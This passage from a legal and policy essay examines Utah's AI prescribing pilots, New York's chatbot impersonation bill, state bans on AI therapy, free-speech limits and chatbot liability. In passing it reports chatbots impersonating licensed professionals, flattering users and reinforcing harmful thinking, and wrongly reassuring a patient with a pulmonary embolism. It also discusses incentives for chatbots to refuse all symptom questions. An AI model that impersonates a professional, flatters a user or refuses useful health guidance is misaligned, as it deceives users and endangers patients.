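ACDIS also doesn't give the number of patients, which affects how precise the 91 percent figure is. With 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84 to 95 percent, while with 1,000 the range would be about 89 to 93. The Associated Press reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

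The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and continuing the pilot requires a new decision from the office.

### From refills to new prescriptions

By then Utah had approved several other companies. Legion Health renews some psychiatric medications, and August AI has another refill pilot. Expect Fitness is allowed to assess patients and recommend physical therapy exercises. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on October 5, 2026, that the state had allowed Nolla Health's AI to write new acne prescriptions, with prices starting at $4.99 a month.

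Nolla's software diagnoses mild acne and chooses among a few treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, the powerful acne drug also known as Accutane. The system blocks or refers patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

The newer agreements also set stricter tests than Doctronic's first one. The figures for Legion come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

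| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software decides | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | New prescriptions for mild acne |
| First-stage review | A doctor approves each renewal | A clinician reviews each renewal | Two doctors approve each prescription |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Above 98% | At least 95% |

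If the states' reviewers measured agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would fail both of the newer tests. Nolla must also show that its software never missed a case it should have stopped. A severe adverse event would pause Nolla's unsupervised prescribing and return every decision to doctors.

A first prescription gives software more authority than a refill does, because no doctor has diagnosed the patient. But it isn't always riskier, since a badly chosen acne cream will usually do less damage than a blood thinner renewed for someone with an ulcer. Under its rule, Utah requires more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo, which is a better guide than whether a prescription is new.

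The pace of expansion is a separate concern. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use leads quickly to a much larger role for AI (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). The office has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

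*AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) reports that by June, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also enacted sandboxes for medical AI, and that seven more states had bills pending. Each of these states will have to decide how much say to give its medical board.

### Whether the board was protecting its trade

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, told the Associated Press that the resistance comes mainly from economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Licensing boards have given people reason to suspect this. In North Carolina, shops and salons began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers. Practicing dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the competitors to stop.

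That dispute led to *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, the 2015 Supreme Court ruling that boards run by practitioners can face antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises them. The Court recognized that board members may confuse their own interests with the public's, though it didn't assume that they act in bad faith.

Utah's board has a similar makeup. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) listed nine doctors, three physician assistants and two public members at its March meeting. Only doctors and physician assistants signed the April letter, so it lacks support from the members who had no professional stake, though this doesn't prove that the public members disagreed. The letter also gave no example of a patient whom the pilot had harmed.

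Other facts make self-interest a less likely motive. Refills take up doctors' time, and Doctronic argued in its proposal that they contribute to burnout, so doctors might welcome losing the work. The acne pilot is more of a threat to doctors' income, because a new prescription usually involves a paid visit, but Utah did not approve it until months after the letter. Still, doctors may have been thinking ahead. Doctronic's cofounder, Adam Oskowitz, envisions software doing so many routine tasks that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

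Public Citizen, a consumer group with no medical practice to protect, also supported the suspension. It argued that the AI office knows about technology policy and should defer to the board on patient safety. According to the Associated Press, the five people overseeing the refill program are AI specialists, and none is a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gets clinical advice from its Clinical AI Advisory Network, which includes a hospital doctor, an emergency physician and a professor of population health sciences with a doctorate in pharmacy. These advisers may know more about a particular drug than anyone on the board. But the office chooses its advisers, and one of its official goals is to foster innovation, so it has an interest in seeing pilots go ahead. The board depends less on the office than these advisers do, and it discusses its concerns in public.

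The dental case is a good reason not to let a medical board veto a competitor by itself, but it doesn't justify keeping the board uninformed. In Utah, the board advises and state officials decide. This already removes the danger the Supreme Court was worried about, because the officials can reject advice that seems to protect doctors' incomes. To use the board's good advice, though, they have to ask for it before the launch.

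Utah's medical board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state's AI policy office and comments on proposals before they are approved. The state could also publish the group's objections alongside its own responses, so that outsiders could judge whether an objection concerned risks to patients, such as bleeding, or doctors' business interests.

Boards would also need to learn more about AI to take on a larger role. Sherman reviewed the public minutes of 63 medical and osteopathic boards and found that only 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023.

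### Licensing software like a doctor

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and his colleagues propose doing this openly, by licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. He compares the present to the early twentieth century in American medicine, before medical schools, boards and other authorities agreed on national standards for training and licensing.

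Utah's AI office is considering a version of the idea. In the version shown in its slides for the board, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle enforcement afterward. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute. People who want strict standards and people who want faster approval can therefore both support a license, and which group gets what it wants will depend on the requirements.

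Supervised practice is the easiest licensing requirement to apply to AI. Phase 1 already resembles a residency, because the software makes decisions and a doctor checks them. But a resident's supervisor can question the patient in person, while Doctronic's reviewers mostly judge what the software wrote down. Independent interviews with some patients would make Phase 1 much more like a residency.

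The examination needs more changes. Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state a comparison of its software with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. The software's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2 percent of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Medical Economics (2026) reported that this analysis helped persuade officials to proceed. But the company's own scientists wrote the study, and treating a new infection is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills first. A useful exam would include many patients whose refill the software ought to refuse, including some who don't volunteer the reason.

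A license for software could be narrower than a doctor's. A medical license covers the whole of medicine, and the profession relies on doctors to recognize their own limits. For software, Utah can authorize a list of drugs and have the software programmed to stop at anything else. Regulators would lose this advantage if a license let a company add new treatments without further tests.

Renewing the license would be harder because an update can change how the software handles every case, whereas a doctor who takes a course is still the same doctor. Under Doctronic's agreement, clinical outcomes are expected to feed back into the system's training and its guidelines are expected to change regularly, so the version that passes phase 1 may not be the version that treats patients in phase 3. A license would have to define which updates require new tests. The software could be retested on the same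 set of difficult cases after each change at little expense, and a larger update could require another full review.

Discipline could work better for software than for doctors in some ways. Utah can end a sandbox agreement for any reason, whereas a doctor usually has a right to a hearing before losing a license. But withdrawing software stops it for every patient at once, and officials may hesitate if thousands of people depend on it for refills. A license should therefore require enough doctors on standby to take over. Under Nolla's agreement, a serious incident puts the software back under supervision without closing the service, which is a sensible intermediate penalty.

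A company can also take on some of a professional's duties. Doctronic is not allowed to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed, and Utah requires companies in the sandbox to carry malpractice insurance or set money aside. Mello points out that courts have not yet settled how liability applies to this kind of AI, so the value of that protection is uncertain.

The division of power between Washington and the states is a practical obstacle. States license people and the FDA regulates medical devices, but software that prescribes could fall under the authority of both. Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has not authorized any AI chatbot and has signaled a hands-off approach. If it keeps to that approach, nobody would carry out the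 first step in the model on Utah's slides.

A license could also mislead patients. Public Citizen objects to phrases such as "AI doctor" because patients may think the software has a doctor's ethical duties. States could use a plainer term, such as "authorization to renew certain drugs," and keep "license" for people.

England avoided the problem with Garfield.Law by authorizing the firm and making named solicitors responsible for its software. Utah also puts a doctor's name on every prescription, but under the Doctronic agreement the Division promised not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI. Restoring the Division's power to discipline would make the named doctor more accountable. One doctor can't personally check thousands of renewals, though, so the Division would have to judge how well the doctor supervised the system, including how often they reviewed its decisions and what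 they did when they found mistakes.

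## New York's chatbot liability bill and the state bans on AI therapy

Utah relaxed its licensing rules so that software could do part of a doctor's job. New York's legislature instead considered a bill to let people sue companies whose chatbots did work reserved for doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Legislators narrowed the bill and then let it stall, but several other states have banned AI therapy.

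### The original New York bill, clause by clause

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. Its supporting memo quoted a news report on psychologists' warnings about chatbots that pose as therapists and reinforce what users already think, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. But the bill's original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covered much more than chatbots posing as therapists.

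The bill applied to a chatbot's "proprietor", meaning any person, company or government body that owns, operates or deploys it. It exempted developers that only license their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI would therefore have been responsible for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, but a clinic that built a chatbot on an OpenAI model would have been responsible for that chatbot. Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor, objects in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the exemption spares the company with the most control over the model. This criticism is fair in the clinic's case, but not for ChatGPT, which Roberts gives as an example. The clinic could partly protect itself with a contract requiring the developer to pay for the model's errors.

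Under the bill, a proprietor could not let its chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human did it. The bill covered medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering, architecture, psychology, social work and mental health counseling, which it identified by their article numbers in state law. A separate clause added law, but the bill did not list accounting.

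The bill didn't define "substantive". Alone, the word could cover any real answer to a health question, but the comparison with a human narrows it, because nobody needs a license to explain what a kidney does. The sentence is worded clumsily, so a lawyer could argue that the comparison limits only "action", which would leave a ban on all substantive information. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, since the ban would then cover recipes and train times. Legislators also dropped a separate ban on "any medical or psychological advice" that was in the first Assembly draft (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025).

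Roberts thinks the comparison with a human is unworkable, partly because New York's rule against practicing law without a license applies only to natural persons. But the comparison would have removed the defense OpenAI is using in Chicago, that ChatGPT isn't a person. Judges also have long experience deciding when a human has practiced without a license.

Under the New York bill, a company could not escape liability "merely by notifying consumers" that they were talking to a chatbot, because the bill prohibited the work itself. Similarly, a person without a license who sets a broken arm breaks the law even after admitting that they aren't a doctor. The word "merely" might have left room for a company that did more, such as referring the user to a professional. Companies also had to display a notice that the chatbot was AI, in letters at least as large as any other text on the website. A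 committee of the state bar supported the bill but thought the size rule was probably impracticable (New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026)).

Under the bill, "a person" could sue for actual damages, and for legal fees if the violation was willful. The bill did not limit this right to the chatbot's users, so Nippon Life might have tried to use such a law to recover its legal costs. Because the bill set no minimum award, someone who had lost a few hundred dollars probably wouldn't have sued.

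### Three questions about a kidney test

Suppose a person with diabetes asks a chatbot what "eGFR" means on a blood test, then what their own result of 28 means, and finally whether to stop taking metformin, a diabetes drug. The original bill would have treated these questions differently because New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease or physical condition.

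| Question | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What does eGFR mean? | Chatbot may answer | Chatbot may answer |
| Mine is 28. What does that mean? | May give general ranges but not a diagnosis | Chatbot may answer |
| Should I stop taking metformin? | Probably may not answer | Chatbot may answer |

The right-hand column assumes that the chatbot doesn't pose as a doctor.

The chatbot could explain, without practicing medicine, that eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. It could also report that doctors call a result between 15 and 29 severely reduced, which anyone can look up. Telling the user that diabetes has damaged their kidneys would be a diagnosis. Many useful answers fall between explanation and diagnosis, and a company could not be sure which of them the bill allowed.

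Advising someone to stop a drug is treatment. But metformin's label lists an eGFR below 30 as a contraindication, so a chatbot would be giving good advice if it told a user with an eGFR of 28 to contact the prescriber that day and ask about stopping. Under the original bill, a cautious company might have had its chatbot quote the label and leave the user to apply it. Most people could probably see that 28 is below 30. They would have more trouble, and most need help, with a drug whose safe dose also depended on age, weight and other medicines.

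### How the bill shrank and stalled

Gonzalez described a narrower aim than the bill's text suggested. In March 2026 she compared chatbots with people who pretend to be doctors and said the law should treat "AI chatbots hallucinating medical licenses" the same way (Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). The Business Council of New York State, which criticized the bill in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, asked the sponsors to limit it to chatbots that claim or imply they have a license. Roberts, another critic, recommended much the same.

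The New York State Senate largely adopted this approach when it amended the bill on May 26. Under the new version, S7263A, a chatbot's operator may not "knowingly permit" it to impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. The amendment removed the right to sue and the ban on substantive advice. The state attorney general would enforce the law instead and could seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. That penalty would be serious for a small role-playing site but minor for OpenAI. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", although its text no longer mentions compensation.

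Operators would also get a new defense if a user intentionally got around the terms of service or safeguards. The defense could help a site like Replika, where White had to tell the chatbot that it was a doctor, more than a site with public characters already labeled as psychiatrists. The amended bill, like the licensing claim in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, does not cover a chatbot that gives bad advice without claiming a license.

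The Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), had 37 sponsors and the same operative text. On June 1 the Assembly moved it to the stage before a final vote. Four days later the Senate sent its own version back to the Rules Committee without voting on it, as it had in June 2025. LegiScan's *NY S07263* listed no later action as of September. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

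New York did enact a different chatbot law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when companion chatbots interact with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law doesn't settle whether an assistant may read an adult's lab results.

### The bans on AI therapy

Several other states modeled their laws on Illinois's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one. The act gives patients no right to sue. No penalties had been reported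 by early December 2026.

The act also limits how therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it counsel clients or write a treatment plan they haven't approved. If they record a session and use AI on it, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and the act makes no exception for results they check themselves. Read literally, this ban could stop a therapist from using software that flags signs of suicidal thinking in a transcript.

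The act also oddly leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. Read literally, the definition would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that, and more likely wanted to exempt physicians from the new limits on AI.

Other states chose different rules, as the table shows. The details come from *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker.

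| State | Main rule for companies | Maximum per violation | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 | No provision for it |
| Nevada | No AI presented as a therapist or doctor, or "specifically programmed" for mental health care | $15,000 | No provision for it |
| Tennessee | No AI advertised as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | Yes |
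| Utah | Mental health chatbots allowed if they disclose that they are AI and the company doesn't sell users' data | $2,500 | No provision for it |

Counts of these states differ because people count different things. In November 2026 Ruder listed seven states with bans: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee restricts only how companies present their products, so six of the seven restrict AI therapy itself. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah, which permits them, but not Colorado or Maine. He lists only laws he could read in an official text. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) listed five states in April, including Idaho, before several of the bans passed.

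Sources also disagree about when Rhode Island's law takes effect. Moen reports that it has been in force since June 22, 2026, while *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists that as the enactment date and January 1, 2027, as the effective date. California's governor vetoed an AI therapy bill, SB 903, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The bill would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and set rules for using AI in formal health care (Ibarra, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, 2026).

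An early effect of these laws may be to change what companies call their products. Newsday reported that the chatbot company Earkick at first avoided the word "therapist". It began using the word to appear in searches after users put it in their reviews, then later dropped therapy and medical terms. The company called the Illinois law "very muddy" and had not limited access there, so users in the state could have had the same conversations with the chatbot after the label changed.

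General-purpose assistants may escape the bans even when people use them for therapy. Nevada's rule probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, because nobody "specifically programmed" it for mental health care. Illinois defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and OpenAI could argue that it provides ChatGPT for general use. If courts agree, the bans will restrict apps that clinicians helped to design but not the assistants that recommended treatments to Flathers and colleagues. Some users would then switch from specialized apps to general assistants, which might be no safer.

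### Whether the rules silence useful advice

Critics of S7263 expected companies to respond by having their chatbots refuse to answer questions. Perkins Coie said companies might filter or abandon health and legal features, and Roberts argued that losing them would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. The state bar's committee shared some of the concern for legitimate uses and urged legislators to proceed one profession at a time, starting where public health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk.

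The original bill was less of a ban than these objections suggest, because only a person with actual damages could sue to enforce the rule on advice. If a chatbot correctly told someone to ask about stopping metformin, the company might have broken the rule, but the user would have had no loss to sue over.

S7263 might have made a chatbot company liable for mistakes that a doctor would not be liable for. Malpractice law excuses errors that a careful doctor could make, but S7263 didn't mention care. A court could have read it to make a company pay for any harmful answer that crossed into medicine, however well the company had tested its chatbot. That would have given companies a strong reason to have their chatbots refuse difficult questions.

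The Business Council also feared that the bill would stop doctors and lawyers from using AI. This seems less likely, since a paralegal can draft a contract for a lawyer without illegally practicing law, and a court could treat supervised software the same way. Still, legislators could have settled the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

The therapy bans have a different weakness: the Illinois department can fine a company even if its chatbot helped the user. Such fines might be justified if nobody can yet tell which chatbots help people and which harm them. A depressed person may not notice that a flattering chatbot is encouraging their worst ideas. But someone on a waiting list or without insurance may have no other help.

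Vermont's law allows AI to provide mental health services in a study that a research review board has approved, according to DHInsights. Illinois has no such exception, though a small closed trial might not count as offering therapy "to the public". A ban that allows no research would be hard to revise, because the state would not learn whether the products had become safe.

### When advice is protected speech

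The First Amendment limits all these laws. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech for its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail this test. Courts are far more lenient when a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Surgery is conduct, but a counseling session that consists only of talk is harder to classify.

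Some lower courts used to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to recognize that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court kept two exceptions. States can require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and can regulate professional conduct even when that involves some speech. For example, states can require doctors to explain an operation's risks because that requirement is part of regulating the operation.

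In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado relied on the conduct exception, arguing that its ban on conversion therapy regulated a treatment. Two lower courts agreed, but Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the counselor's speech "does not become 'conduct' just because a government says so" (quoted in ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). The Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny and, as SCOTUSblog reported, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

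The Court based its decision in *Chiles* on viewpoint discrimination, but the Illinois ban and the original S7263 favor no viewpoint, since they forbid advice to stop a drug and advice to keep taking it equally. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, stressed that viewpoint was the basis for the ruling, so at least two justices might be more lenient toward a neutral rule. But *The First Amendment in Therapy*, a law review article, reports that the majority also treated laws that target speech by its content as presumptively unconstitutional. A rule against medical advice is hard to describe without referring to content.

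In an older case, Texas disciplined a veterinarian, Ronald Hines, for advising pet owners by email without examining their animals in person. The state put him on probation for a year and fined him $500, although nobody had complained that he harmed an animal. The Fifth Circuit ruled for him in 2024, noting that Texas allowed remote advice for human patients without an in-person examination.

States have a better argument when they regulate who may practice rather than what a practitioner may tell a patient. New Jersey requires out-of-state doctors to get a New Jersey license before treating patients there by video. Two doctors and three residents sued, as Brach Eichler's *Third Circuit Upholds New Jersey Physician Licensure Requirement for Provision of Telemedicine* (2026) recounts. On August 31, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the rule in an opinion by Judge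 Hardiman (2026). The court found that the requirement fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and doesn't trigger strict scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*.

The Illinois ban, like New Jersey's rule, reserves a service for license holders. But a doctor in another state can apply for a New Jersey license, and the court thought the burden on doctors was not substantial (Stainton, in *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth*). An AI system can't get a therapist's license, so the Illinois rule shuts it out unless a therapist conducts the session. A company could argue that this censors a whole source of advice. Illinois could answer that tradition supports keeping unqualified advisers out, and that nobody has yet shown that software is qualified.

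The amended S7263A would be the easiest to defend, because states have long been able to punish people for pretending to be doctors. The original bill would have been the hardest, because it let private individuals sue over "information", a term it left undefined. But none of these rulings concerned AI, and a court would also have to decide whose speech a chatbot's answers are. Even if software has no right to speak, users may have a right to receive its answers, and patients were among the plaintiffs in the New Jersey case.

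### Whether lawsuits could replace a license

Another option is to let any chatbot give advice but make its company pay when the advice does harm, as malpractice suits already make doctors pay. The Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, could show how far ordinary law holds chatbot companies liable without a special statute. He filed it in a California state court and alleges that ChatGPT often mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360.

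In a negligence claim, the pastor would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his injury. Doctors clearly owe their patients such a duty, but it is less settled whether OpenAI owes one to each of its users, and the company could argue that its terms warned him not to rely on ChatGPT. A product liability claim would avoid part of this problem by focusing on whether a safer design was available. He might point to models that screen for urgent symptoms before offering reassurance.

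Causation may be harder to prove. People in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate urgency with or without AI, so OpenAI could argue that the pastor would have delayed care anyway. His best evidence against this would be the conversation, if it shows that he was considering going to the hospital until ChatGPT reassured him. A saved transcript is much better evidence than a patient's memory of what a doctor said. The spiritual guidance could also help him by explaining why he trusted the answers, but it might strengthen an argument that he is suing over protected speech.

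Liability has advantages over a ban. It penalizes only harmful advice, and a company that loses one case can change its model for every user. It also suits companies that can afford to pay damages. One reason to license human advisers is that an impostor may have no money by the time a victim sues. This is less of a worry with OpenAI than with the maker of a small companion app.

But private lawsuits miss small and hidden harms. Suppose a chatbot's mistake about a common drug costs each of 5,000 people $1,000 in medical bills. The total is $5 million, but nobody would spend $50,000 on lawyers and expert witnesses to recover $1,000. The users could try to sue as a group, but each had a different conversation and might have relied on it differently. Some would never find out that the advice was wrong. State officials can act on a pattern of harm even when no single user would sue. Levy reported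 that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

Liability can also make a company too cautious. If ChatGPT sends a hundred people with blood clots to the hospital in time, OpenAI earns nothing extra, but it may owe millions to one person ChatGPT wrongly reassured. Refusing all questions about symptoms would look cheaper to the company even if answering them saved lives. Doctors face a similar imbalance, but they get paid for seeing patients and can't easily refuse to discuss symptoms.

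A legislature could reduce this problem by giving companies some protection in return for safety work. Utah already does this for mental health chatbots. According to Moen, a company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defense if the state later accuses it of a violation. But a company can write a good policy for a bad chatbot, so the protection would mean more if it depended on an independent test with real users, including some who need to be told to go to the hospital.
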